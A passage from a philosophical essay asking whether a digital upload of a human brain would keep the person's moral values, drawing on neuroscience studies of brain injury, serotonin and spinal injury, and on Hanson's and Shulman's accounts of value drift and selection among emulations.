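A faithful copy does not have to do exactly what the original would have done on every occasion. Suppose that the original and the copy face the same choices in the same order, and that each time there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they choose differently. (The figure is invented, since nobody can measure the real one.) The chance that they agree on all of the first thousand choices is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is about 37 per cent. So there is about a 63 per cent chance that they have parted by the thousandth decision:

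1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The chance that the two have differed at least once passes one half at the 693rd decision, which would come within a week for someone who makes a hundred decisions a day. Reducing the chance of a difference at each decision to 0.01 per cent only postpones this to about the tenth week. After the first difference the calculation no longer applies, because the two then face different choices. One may have accepted a dinner invitation, for example, while the other stayed at home.

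The copy's divergence from the original within a week does not show that its values have changed, because real brains are noisy. If the original could live the same week again from Monday morning, with slightly different noise in her neurons, she would diverge from her own first run too. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers says that a simulation need not repeat what a person did on a given occasion, as long as it does something she might have done had the noise been a little different. The useful test is therefore whether the copy diverges from the original more often than two runs of the original would diverge from each other. If both rates are 0.1 per cent, copying has added no further divergence.

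People with identical characters can act differently quite often. Suppose the honest shopper gives back extra change 95 times out of 100 and keeps it the other five times, when she is distracted or in a bad mood. If chance alone decides when she lapses, she and an exact copy would act differently on 9.5 per cent of occasions (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). A copy that gives the change back only 90 times out of 100 would differ from her on 14 per cent of occasions. Someone who saw the original and a copy act differently once could hardly tell which kind of copy it was, although the second kind keeps the money twice as often as she does. Finding out how often a copy lapses would take many trials, which makes its fidelity hard to test.

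A copy's act can be put down to noise only if the original might have done the same under slightly different noise. Most of us know people who might, on a bad day, keep a twenty-pound note they found in the street, but who would never hit a child. If a copy of such a person hit a child even once, without extraordinary provocation, that would be good evidence that the copying had gone wrong, even if the copy had behaved well a thousand times before.

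### Whether a copy would care about its original

A copy with the original's values will probably have some attitude towards the original, if the original is still alive. In the 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth makes two claims about that attitude. The first, which he calls weak upload sufficiency, is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. He imagines an emulation of a psychologically normal woman that has a comfortable virtual home and more power than anyone else in the world. He thinks it would protect the woman, improve her life with some wisdom, and not want anyone to take her apart for her atoms without her consent.

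The second claim, strong upload sufficiency, is that near-perfect agreement between an emulation and its original is possible. In the claim's most demanding form, the emulation would act to carry out what the original wanted before the upload, even if the original wanted nothing in particular for the emulation. Wyeth is confident of the weak claim but thinks the strong one is approximately true only of some people. Both claims are part of a larger case in which he suggests that aligning an AI system with a person may be impossible unless the system contains a copy of that person.

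He allows several exceptions. An emulation run 10,000 times faster than its surroundings might go insane, and torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original. If an original forced his emulation to work constantly for no reward, it might plot to take over his life. He expects even a well-treated emulation to drift away from its original unless it keeps studying him, and he suspects that near-perfect agreement would usually decay into the weaker kind of caring eventually.

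Wyeth does not defend the weak claim at length because he says he has never seen a solid argument against it. He mostly reports his own feelings. He cares about future versions of himself about equally whatever they run on, and he expects that as an emulation he would be sentimental about his original. He already avoids squashing bugs, half-seriously, as practice for not turning against himself. This is decent evidence about Wyeth but weaker evidence about a typical person, because people who write essays about uploading have had unusual amounts of time to get used to the idea of a copy.

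The argument that a faithful copy keeps the person's values implies neither claim. It implies only that the copy will treat the original as the original would have treated someone else with the same memories and a rival claim to the same life. A generous person's copy will probably treat the original generously, but a perfect copy of a man who despises himself may despise the original. Caring "at least a little" is also a low bar, since most people care that much about strangers and still compete with them for housing.

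### The father who wants to raise his child himself

Indexical values, such as a parent's wish to raise his child himself, are the hardest test of these claims. Suppose a father has this wish and also wants his daughter to grow up happy, whoever raises her. A non-destructive scan leaves him alive, and his copy wakes with both wishes. They agree about her happiness and might work well together on it. But each would also say "I want to raise her myself" and mean a different person. They are in conflict because the copy has kept the father's disposition exactly.

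An online commenter on Wei Dai's 2011 essay *Where do selfish values come from?* compared this kind of self-reference, of which the father's wish is an example, to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data in a file. The same number points to different data if someone copies it to a computer with different files, but it still points to the right data if someone moves the whole computer.

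Another participant in the same discussion imagined an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the resulting two will then choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other. Beforehand, the egoist can expect to benefit as either of them, so he hopes that whoever gets the choice will give the other the two units. Afterwards, whoever gets the choice is still an egoist and takes the one unit. His values haven't changed, but he does what he had hoped he wouldn't do. Durham's resolve in *Permutation City* failed in much the same way. A promise made before the scan would help only if the egoist also keeps promises even when breaking them would benefit him.

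Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has himself uploaded and survives as BioDave, alongside a copy called DigiDave. The two might fight over Dave's possessions and friends. Most people would say that BioDave keeps them and that DigiDave has no claim on them. Chalmers uses the case to ask whether BioDave or DigiDave is Dave, but whatever the answer, DigiDave wakes up loving Dave's friends and thinking of Dave's house as home. If the copying was faithful, he will feel their loss as keenly as Dave would have.

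The conflict is milder when the original is about to die. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1987) imagined meeting a replica of himself and learning that he would soon die. The replica tells him not to worry, because it will continue his life, look after his children and write the book he has planned. This would satisfy a father who mainly wants his children to have a loving parent, but one who wants to be that parent himself may feel that the replica is only a very good substitute.

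It also matters whether two people can have what they want at the same time. Wyeth gives an example from his own life: he wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and it would not be enough for him that someone else solved them. That wish refers to him as clearly as the father's wish refers to the father, but a copy that shared it would take nothing from him, because there are plenty of problems for both. The father and his copy, however, would have to share the child's only childhood. They could take alternate weeks, as divorced parents do, but each would then have half of what he wanted.

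Wyeth acknowledges that it must be possible to "re-center" a person's values on the emulation, and that this can fail when the values are highly indexical. The father's case could go two ways, and neither fits strong upload sufficiency. If the copy now wants to raise the girl itself, it is faithful to the father's character but is his rival. If it wants the original to raise her, it is content to stand aside. It would then be an ideal agent for the father but would not have his disposition, unless he too would have stood aside in the copy's place.

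Some parents' copies would give way to the original. A father who loves his daughter, isn't jealous and is sentimental about his former self might produce a faithful copy that does this, and Wyeth presumably thinks the strong claim holds for people like him. But if a father has already fought a custody case, his copy is more likely to start a new one.

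## The view that moral character depends on the living body

People who think that moral character depends on the living body can agree that honesty is a disposition and that a perfect duplicate of a whole person would be as honest as she is, but they doubt that a computer model of her brain would be such a duplicate. Suppose a woman sees a child run into the road. Her heart pounds, her stomach tightens, and she grabs the child's arm before she has had time to think. She knows what an injury is like because she has been hurt, and like the child she can die. On this view, caring is something a vulnerable animal does with its whole body, so a copy of only her brain would leave out much of what makes her care.

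*Can We Cheat Death via Mind-Uploading?*, an essay on the publisher De Gruyter's blog, traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought that our mental life expresses our nature as a particular kind of living organism. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, puts it more personally in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts."

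The view combines three claims, and people often defend one of them with evidence for another:

- Moral feeling uses signals from the body, so a mind that received none would feel and judge differently.
- Needs and mortality give values their point, so a mind that needed nothing and could not die would have little reason to keep them.
- A simulation of a living thing is not alive, and only living things can care about anything.

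A neurologist might be sure that a racing heart matters to conscience and still see no reason why a computer could not supply one.

### Signals from the body

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people decide partly by means of somatic markers, bodily reactions that the brain has learned to attach to particular kinds of choice. Suppose a boy cheats a friend, the friend finds out, and the boy feels sick to his stomach with shame. His brain links the situation to that feeling. The next time he thinks of cheating, his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, sets off a fainter version of the same reaction. He feels uneasy and drops the idea before he has worked out whether he would get away with it. Without the marker, he would have to rely on reasoning about whether he would be caught, and he might conclude that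 he could cheat safely.

Damasio also allowed for a shortcut, the "as-if body loop". The brain can sometimes produce the activity that a bodily reaction would have caused, without waiting for the body to react. If adults rely mostly on this shortcut, conscience depends less on the body itself than on the brain's model of the body, which a brain scan for uploading would capture.

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so researchers can measure bodily reactions with electrodes on the hand. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a review article, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a dilemma about hurting someone are less likely to approve of the harm. But this is only a correlation, and people may sweat because they have already rejected the harm. Studying patients who have lost these reactions is a better test.

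### Brain injury and dementia

Koenigs, Young and colleagues, including Damasio, studied six such patients in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). Burst aneurysms or tumour surgery had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of their brains. All six had impaired skin responses to disturbing pictures, and five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, according to interviews and family reports. Yet their intellects were largely intact, and one had a verbal IQ of 142. Patients like these can usually still state moral rules.

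The six patients, twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage to other parts of the brain read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one described. The groups gave similar answers when the scenario was not a moral one, or when the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. But on the 21 scenarios about harming someone directly, the odds that a patient would say yes were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

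The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's own baby to save a number of people, where the odds were 4.7 and 5.4 times as high. In the other eight cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, every patient refused, as did nearly everyone else. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still applied the rules they knew, one against harming people and one for saving as many as possible, but lacked the revulsion that usually resolves conflicts between them.

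This may be a moral loss even if the patients gave the right answers, as many utilitarian philosophers would say they did. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2018 review, reports that people with this damage judge others mostly by outcomes and neglect intentions. They might therefore see little wrong with an attempted poisoning if the victim happened not to drink the tea. Few moral philosophers of any school would want to judge people this way.

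Six patients is a small sample, and the difference from the healthy group on the hard cases only just reached statistical significance. But other teams have since found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten studies of patients with this damage, other frontal injuries, or the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that shrinks the frontal lobes. All these groups were more willing than comparison groups to harm one person for the sake of several.

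The explanation is less certain than the finding. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with the same kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple lack of emotion cannot explain both results, and notes that the money in the game was real while the dilemmas were imaginary. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the injury reduces concern for others but leaves patients quick to anger when provoked. That sounds plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, say that the region's precise function is still unclear.

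Damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, can push judgement the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave similar dilemmas to patients with this damage. The patients were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save others, and they had stronger skin responses, a sign of arousal. Modelling part of the brain badly could therefore shift an upload's moral judgement in either direction, depending on the part.

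Brain injury and disease also affect how people behave. The review *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to the lower frontal lobes before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that repeated correction fails to change. Frontotemporal dementia changes behaviour late in life, often in people who had behaved well for decades. In 2015 Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues examined the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco. They found criminal behaviour that had begun during the illness in 37 per cent of patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, compared with 8 per cent of those with Alzheimer's. The offences included theft, traffic violations and unwanted sexual advances.

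These cases count against the view that having a conscience means knowing the rules. But they don't show that a conscience needs anything outside the skull, because the injury or disease destroyed brain tissue, and a faithful emulation would include that tissue. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also both registers how good or bad things are and helps trigger the body's reactions to them. A patient who has lost the region has lost both functions, so we can't tell from his answers which loss changed his judgement.

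### Drugs, hormones and electrodes

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues changed the brain chemistry of healthy volunteers (24 of them, according to an NEJM summary). Each took citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs serotonin's action in the synapses, and on other occasions a placebo or a drug that acts on noradrenaline. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. On citalopram, people were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that nearly all the effect on moral judgement came from the more empathetic volunteers.

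For a later experiment, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real pain. They gave 89 healthy people either citalopram or a placebo. Each person then made 172 choices between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. At the end a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out. Leaving aside a correction for people's greater sensitivity to losses, the researchers modelled the value of accepting a change as

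(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ (kappa) measures how much the person minds causing pain. Someone with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ near one would give up a great deal of money to prevent a single shock.

Citalopram raised κ. People on the placebo needed about 44p for each shock to the stranger, and people on citalopram needed 73p. The amount they needed for a shock to themselves rose just as steeply, from 35p to 60p, so the drug made them more reluctant to cause pain in general, not more altruistic. In a second group of 86 people, levodopa, which raises dopamine, largely removed the extra weight that people normally gave to the stranger's pain, and those who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks on average.

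If one dose of a common antidepressant can make people willing to pay two thirds more to spare a stranger pain within hours of taking it, the people who build an upload could change its moral choices as much by setting its serotonin level wrongly, and they would not find the mistake by checking the map of its neural connections.

But the effect may not last. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023), 32 healthy people took the active component of citalopram for about 26 days and 34 others took a placebo. The tests included a moral judgement task and the ultimatum game, and the groups did not differ on any of the social or emotional measures after correction for the number of comparisons. The brain may adapt over several weeks, or these tests may be less sensitive than ones that use real shocks.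 The earlier results may also be partly due to chance. In *Tryptophan-enriched diet or 5-hydroxytryptophan supplementation given in a randomized controlled trial*, 77 people took a substance that the body turns into serotonin. They judged characters more harshly in stories where someone behaves badly but everything turns out well, and no differently in the other three kinds of story.

Oxytocin, like serotonin, affects how people judge harm. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* describes an experiment in which the hormone increased people's guilt and shame about deliberate harm and made them less willing to approve of it. This effect was strongest in people with low empathy, whereas citalopram had mainly affected people with high empathy. So an engineer could not restore an upload's conscience by simulating more of a single chemical.

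Deep brain stimulation is a more doubtful case. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease, and doctors have described patients who became manic or reckless once the current was on. Ethicists have written a great deal about whether the treatment changes people's personalities, but in 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reported that they had searched more than 1,500 articles and found very little first-hand evidence that it does. The effects of the electrodes are also hard to separate from other causes. Parkinson's itself affects mood, doctors usually adjust the patient's drugs after the operation, and a man who can suddenly walk again may treat his wife differently for that reason alone.

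A permanent drip of cocaine would soon change someone's values by changing how his brain works. People who hold the bodily view sometimes cite drugs as proof that the mind is more than the brain, arguing that he would have different values but the same brain. The example is a good reason to copy the brain's chemistry along with its wiring, but it doesn't support the idea that the chemicals have to be real.

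### Emotion after spinal cord injury

To find out whether the rest of the body matters, we need to study people whose brains are intact but receive fewer signals from the body. People with a complete injury high in the spinal cord come fairly close. They can no longer feel most of the body, and their brains can no longer make the heart race or the palms sweat in the usual way.

In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, published interviews with 25 men who had spinal injuries. Many said their anger and fear had weakened, especially those with injuries highest on the spine, and some described a cold anger that was more like a thought than a feeling. But they also said they had become more sentimental and cried more easily at partings. Hohmann had to rely on the men's memories of their feelings before the injury, which had also changed nearly everything else in their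 lives. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found a much smaller loss. The people they studied still reported strong emotions, and many said that feelings such as love and sadness were at least as intense as before.

People who have never been able to move their arms or legs also fall in love, feel guilty and keep promises. If surgeons replaced one such woman's brain with a perfect emulation and connected it to the same nerves, it is hard to see why she would stop loving her sister.

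This evidence counts against the strongest form of the claim about bodily signals, that conscience would fade as soon as the signals did, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form. A spinal injury leaves intact the face, the hormones in the blood and the vagus nerve, which connects the gut and heart to the brain and bypasses the spinal cord. Nobody has ever lived with none of these, as an upload with no simulated body would. Hohmann's men may also have been relying on Damasio's shortcut, which their brains had learned during years of ordinary bodily feedback. An upload copied from an adult would have learned it too, but nobody knows how long it would keep working without bodily feedback to correct it.

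### Needs and mortality

Some people think that values matter because people have needs and will die. On this view, courage matters because people can be hurt, and sharing food is generous because the giver might want it. A paralysed woman's values still have this basis, because her body needs food and will die. A mind that could not starve or die might remember why it once admired courage and generosity, yet find no use for them in its own life.

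The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument of this kind in an essay on *The Makropulos Case*, a play about a woman who has taken an elixir and lived for more than three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose. Williams thought that people go on living for particular projects and attachments, and that anyone with a settled character would eventually exhaust them. The woman could find new ones by becoming a different sort of person, but then it would be unclear why the original woman should want that future. Someone who uploaded their mind to keep their character forever would also have to choose between boredom and becoming a different sort of person.

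The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, an introduction to an interview with the philosopher and biologist, describes a more basic link between need and value. Living beings have to keep regenerating themselves, so they must judge what is important for staying alive. Things matter to a bacterium, in a minimal sense, because it will die if it swims the wrong way. Jaeger argues that nothing matters in that way to a computer program.

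This objection to uploading confuses having a value with having an occasion to act on it. A lifeguard who retires to the desert does not become a coward, even if she never saves anyone again. An upload would start with the values of someone who had been hungry, tired and mortal all their life. Nothing in Williams's argument suggests that it would lose them immediately, since the heroine in his example lost hers only after three centuries.

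An upload would probably still have needs, too. In the same McGovern Institute article, the neuroscientist Alan Jasanoff asks what would give such a life a sense of purpose, but also how an upload could escape the virtual equivalents of suffering and death. Like the poor Copies in *Permutation City*, it would need electricity, computing time and people willing to keep it running. Most of what people care about also concerns the needs of others. A doctor who is immune to a disease can still be devoted to the patients who have it, and an upload could still care about a daughter who breaks her leg.

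### Whether a simulation can be alive

The claim that only living things can care does not depend on what an upload feels or needs. In *The Cyborg Myth*, a lecture at the Medical University of Vienna, Jaeger (2026) says that a copy of your consciousness in the cloud is "just a simulation" and not you. He says that people who think otherwise have confused a map with the territory.

His argument starts from how a cell makes itself. The cell builds chains of amino acids from nutrients, and these fold into working proteins only if the cell's acidity and mix of salts are right. The membrane maintains those conditions with the help of embedded proteins that pump substances in and out. But the cell has to make the membrane and the pumps through the same processes that depend on them. The parts of a cell therefore produce one another, and nobody assembles them from outside. Engineers, by contrast,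 build a computer's hardware, and the software can't rebuild the machine it runs on.

Jaeger concludes that a cell keeps remaking its own rules, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. He relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that a simulation can never capture all the possible behaviour of an organism. If he is right, nobody could be sure that a chip does everything the neuron it replaced did. Engineers can replace a ship's planks because they know what a plank is for, but Jaeger thinks a neuron has no such definite job.

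Jaeger is right that neurons do far more than fire, and that anyone who modelled only their electrical signals would be guessing about the rest. But he is unfair to Chalmers when he says that the thought experiment of replacing neurons one by one assumes they communicate only by firing, because Chalmers also allowed for chemical signals and glial cells. Jaeger is also inconsistent about evidence. He tells his opponents to prove him wrong by carrying out the replacement, but elsewhere in the lecture he says that their view can't be tested even in principle, and that whether present kinds of computer could support a self is not an open empirical question.

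Even if Rosen was right, it is unclear how much an upload would lose. Jaeger accepts that people can simulate what cells do, as long as nobody expects the simulation to cover every possible future. Ordinary honesty does not seem to require a simulation that complete. The honest shopper's copy has to respond to a cashier's mistake as she might have, and a model could do that even if it missed many strange things her neurons might do in other circumstances. The gaps would matter more in the long run, because if real neurons keep acquiring new ways to behave and simulated ones don't, the copy might slowly become more rigid than the original would have been.

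Jaeger (2023) makes a related claim about ability, arguing that living beings face mostly ill-defined problems, while an algorithm works in a small world where every problem is well-defined. This could matter for conscience, because much of being kind is noticing that something is wrong before anyone says so, as when a friend realizes that a joke was partly serious. An upload that couldn't do this would be less kind, but its friends would notice fairly soon, and they could describe the problem without a theory of life.

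Jaeger ends the lecture by suggesting that our living organization enables us to feel, desire and judge. He says least about how self-maintenance would lead to concern for others, which is the most important step here. An organism certainly works to keep itself alive, but caring about someone else is very different and can even put its survival at risk, as when a woman runs into the road to save a child. Her concern for children may well have evolved from older mechanisms for staying alive, but that would not show that the concern ends when those mechanisms stop.

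Other writers defend more cautious versions. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, but he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012), sees little reason to expect that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any at all. Both arguments are about consciousness, so they cast doubt on an upload's values only if caring requires feeling. Someone who thinks it does could accept all the findings of the brain-injury studies and still say that a perfect upload cares about nothing.

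### Simulating the body as well

Functionalists can reply that an upload's builders could simulate the body too. The brain has only a few ways of detecting what the body is doing. Nerves carry some of the signals, and the blood carries others, such as hormones, sugar and heat. If the model supplies the same signals at the same times, the simulated brain will respond as the real one would have. When the upload sees a child run into a simulated road, its brain signals a model of the adrenal glands, adrenaline rises in its simulated blood, its simulated heart beats faster, and signals about these changes return to the brain. The builders would not need to model every cell of the liver, as long as they reproduced the liver's effects on the blood.

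Simulating the body as well as the brain answers the claim about bodily signals, at least in principle. It would be harder in practice, because the simulated body would have to match the original. People's hearts and guts differ, and a person's brain has spent decades learning what its own body's signals mean. If an upload were given a standard simulated body whose heart beat ten times a minute faster than the original's, it might feel slightly anxious all the time, without being able to discover why, and make its moral decisions in that state. Someone would therefore have to measure the person's body as well as scan the brain, preferably while the person was still alive.

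Simulating the body only partly answers the claim about needs. A simulated stomach can make an upload hungry, but if nothing happens when it doesn't eat, the hunger is more like a recurring itch than a need. The builders could make the need real by having the program stop permanently when the simulated body starves, and by keeping no backups. The upload would then have as much to lose as anyone else. But it would be strange to make someone able to die for the sake of her courage, since most people who want to be uploaded want it in order to avoid dying.

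The reply does not address the claim that a simulation is not alive. Someone who thinks a simulated brain only describes a brain will think the same of a simulated brain with a simulated liver. To answer this objection, functionalists have to return to their argument that the pattern of causes matters and the material does not. A more accurate model will not persuade someone who rejects that argument.

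### What a copy of the wiring would lose

Nobody is close to simulating a human body and brain in this detail, and a project short of money or data might settle for the wiring diagram. Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades, yet nobody has managed to reproduce its brain activity in a computer. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student working on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute article that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

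A human copy built from wiring alone might not work at all. If it did, the builders would have filled in the missing chemistry with guesses or averages. Its knowledge would probably suffer least, since the brain-injured patients could still recite moral rules and the volunteers on citalopram had forgotten nothing. The copy might remember every promise the woman had made and give sensible answers to questions about ethics. It would be more likely to differ from her in how much it was bothered by things like the thought of hurting a stranger or the memory of having hurt a friend. It might also get angry too easily, because the same chemistry helps control temper.

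An intelligence test could easily miss these faults. The patients whom Koenigs and colleagues studied had normal or above-normal IQs, and their loss of guilt and empathy showed up in clinical interviews and in reports from spouses and other relatives. A wiring-only copy of a woman might likewise do well on laboratory tests, while her husband noticed within a week that she no longer minded making him cry.

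## The view that values survive the transfer and change afterwards

Some people who worry about uploads assume a far better copy than one made from the brain's wiring alone. They accept that an upload could wake with its original's conscience intact, but they expect its later life to change it for the worse. This was the view of the participant in the 2013 forum discussion who trusted an upload in its first minute but not in its 999,999th.

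Biological people change too, so anyone who holds the view has to name something that would change an upload more. The usual candidates are a much longer life, isolation, new power, self-editing, augmentation and pressure from whoever runs the hardware. These all act on individuals, whereas selection can change what uploads care about as a group even if no individual upload changes.

### More time than anyone has lived

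The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, treats 1,000 times human speed as typical for working emulations, which he calls ems. At that speed, an upload would live about two years and nine months in a day. If its owner went away for a fortnight, it would be 38 years older when he came back. Even if it had changed no more than people normally do in 38 years, he might think something had gone wrong with it.

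Psychologists have some evidence about how much people change in 50 years. In 2019 Rodica Damian and colleagues compared personality questionnaires that 1,795 Americans had filled in at high school with their answers half a century later. After allowing for measurement error, they found an average correlation of 0.31. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to the others, and 0 would mean that the early answers predicted nothing. If every further half-century weakened the link by the same factor, the correlation after 200 years would be

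0.31⁴ ≈ 0.01

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 190 years of experience in ten weeks. By then, the original person's character would be almost useless for predicting the upload's.

This is probably too pessimistic, because the participants were teenagers at the start and adults change more slowly. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that students at Bennington College in Vermont, many of them from conservative families, became more liberal while they were there. Researchers traced the women in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and most had kept their liberal views. Hanson expects uploads to become less flexible with age too, so that within a few subjective centuries they could not compete with younger ones and would have to retire. He is talking about skills, but a mind that can no longer learn a new job may also be less likely to change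 its moral values.

No one has lived for two centuries, let alone ten, so nobody could say what the original person would have been like by then. If the upload became cold and strange over that time, the same might happen to anyone who lived that long.

In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues reported that adults of all ages thought their values had changed more in the past decade than they would in the next. They may have exaggerated their past changes, but they may also have underestimated what was to come. If they underestimated the future changes, we shouldn't rely much on anyone's confidence that they would still be altruistic as an upload.

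### Isolation and power

A fast upload would lose touch with slower people even if everyone meant well. Suppose the daughter who promised to visit her father every Sunday becomes an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. She would experience 19 years between visits, and an hour's conversation would take her nearly six weeks unless she slowed down for it. She might keep her promise for a calendar year, though this would be extremely hard, but her father would become someone she had known mainly in the distant past.

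She would probably spend most of her time with other fast uploads. Hanson calculates that two uploads running at this speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware was within about 15 kilometres, so even they would have to live close together. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, Hanson expects their society to be more conformist than ours, because most of an upload's companions would be near-copies of itself or copies of a few familiar people. Newcomb thought the Bennington women had stayed liberal partly because they had married and befriended people who agreed with them. Copies of one person might keep one another's values steady in the same way, but they could also drift together without noticing, since nobody around them would be different.

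If an upload abused a new power on the first day, its values would not necessarily have changed. A faithful copy would at first use the power as the original would have, and the original may never have had the chance to abuse it, like Ira Graves before he acquired an android's strength. Drift would begin only if having the power altered what the upload cared about. A manager who can dismiss anyone hears fewer complaints, concludes that he is a considerate boss, and gradually stops asking. An upload that could pause or delete its critics would hear even fewer complaints. After a century, outsiders could hardly tell whether it had become callous or had always been callous.

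### Editing, augmentation and the owner of the hardware

Suppose an upload turns down her feelings of guilt slightly so that she can sleep. The next week she considers turning them down a little more, and the idea bothers her less than it did the first time because she now feels less guilt. Each change is small and has a sensible reason, but she might have refused the whole series if offered it at the start.

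The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward over time. He warns that without a fixed purpose based on inborn drives, a mind can become nihilistic. Hanson is less worried, because he thinks the brain is too complicated to allow more than a limited set of useful tweaks. He doubts that uploads would lose any major human capacity completely, but he expects some of them to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. He treats this as a modest change, though it would be a large one for the father who wanted to raise his child himself.

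Augmentation can change what someone does without changing what she values. A woman who learns that a flood-relief charity wastes its money will stop giving to it, though she cares about flood victims as much as ever. An upload that became much cleverer might make thousands of such corrections, and its friends might mistake them for a change in its values. The greater danger is that whatever makes a mind cleverer also affects something else about it. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) imagines experimenters who alter the software of many copies to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The experimenters would delete the failures and build the next generation from the few copies that worked better.

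The experimenters would probably be testing for productivity, not conscience. A single dose of citalopram changed how much money people would give up to spare a stranger pain, and a treatment for concentration might have a similar effect that no one measured. Shulman adds that the experimenters might go ahead even if they knew about such effects. When a rival's small advantage could push a whole group of uploads below subsistence, competition could force everyone to adopt changes that risked insanity or altered values.

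Whoever owns the hardware could also use threats. Hanson argues that pain is a poor way to motivate people in advanced jobs, because employers today hardly ever use it. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that employers don't use it because their workers would quit. Uploads might have no way to quit, and Stalin's nuclear scientists worked very effectively in fear of execution. Caplan's reply is convincing about obedience, but a woman who lies under threat may still hate lying. Her values would be more likely to change if she had to lie every day for a century and needed a way to cope with it.

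An owner could also prevent change. Shulman suggests deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. No copy would live long enough for its values to drift, so a government could staff its whole police force with copies of one person whose loyalties never changed. He points out that this could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Whether stability is good therefore depends on which values someone chooses to preserve, though people who worry about value drift sometimes write as if stability were the safe outcome.

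### Selection changes the population without changing anyone

Suppose that 1 per cent of uploads belong to lineages that accept copying for a job and deletion when it is finished. (A lineage is an upload together with all the copies that descend from it.) These lineages grow by 10 per cent a round because employers like them, while the rest grow by 5 per cent. The figures are invented. After n rounds, the number of willing uploads for every unwilling one is

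(1 ÷ 99) × (1.10 ÷ 1.05)ⁿ

This ratio reaches 1 after about 99 rounds, when the willing make up half the population. They make up 9 per cent after 50 rounds and 99 per cent after 198.

No upload in this example has changed its mind. The unwilling object to deletion as strongly as before, and at the halfway point there are about 125 times as many of them as at the start. But to someone who saw the population only at the start and the end, it would seem to have been persuaded to accept deletion, and they might waste time looking for what had persuaded it.

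The economy Hanson describes doubles about once a month. If the willing lineages doubled that often, they would reach half the population in under 14 months. With a smaller advantage they would take much longer, about 485 rounds if they grew by 6 per cent a round instead of 10.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already predicted that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Shulman gives detailed reasons why lineages willing to be copied and deleted would win. An employer could save an upload at its most alert, copy that state for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times on jobs lasting less than an hour. It would also require enormous numbers of deletions, and uploads that wanted to survive would try to escape. He expects the market to favour what he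 calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

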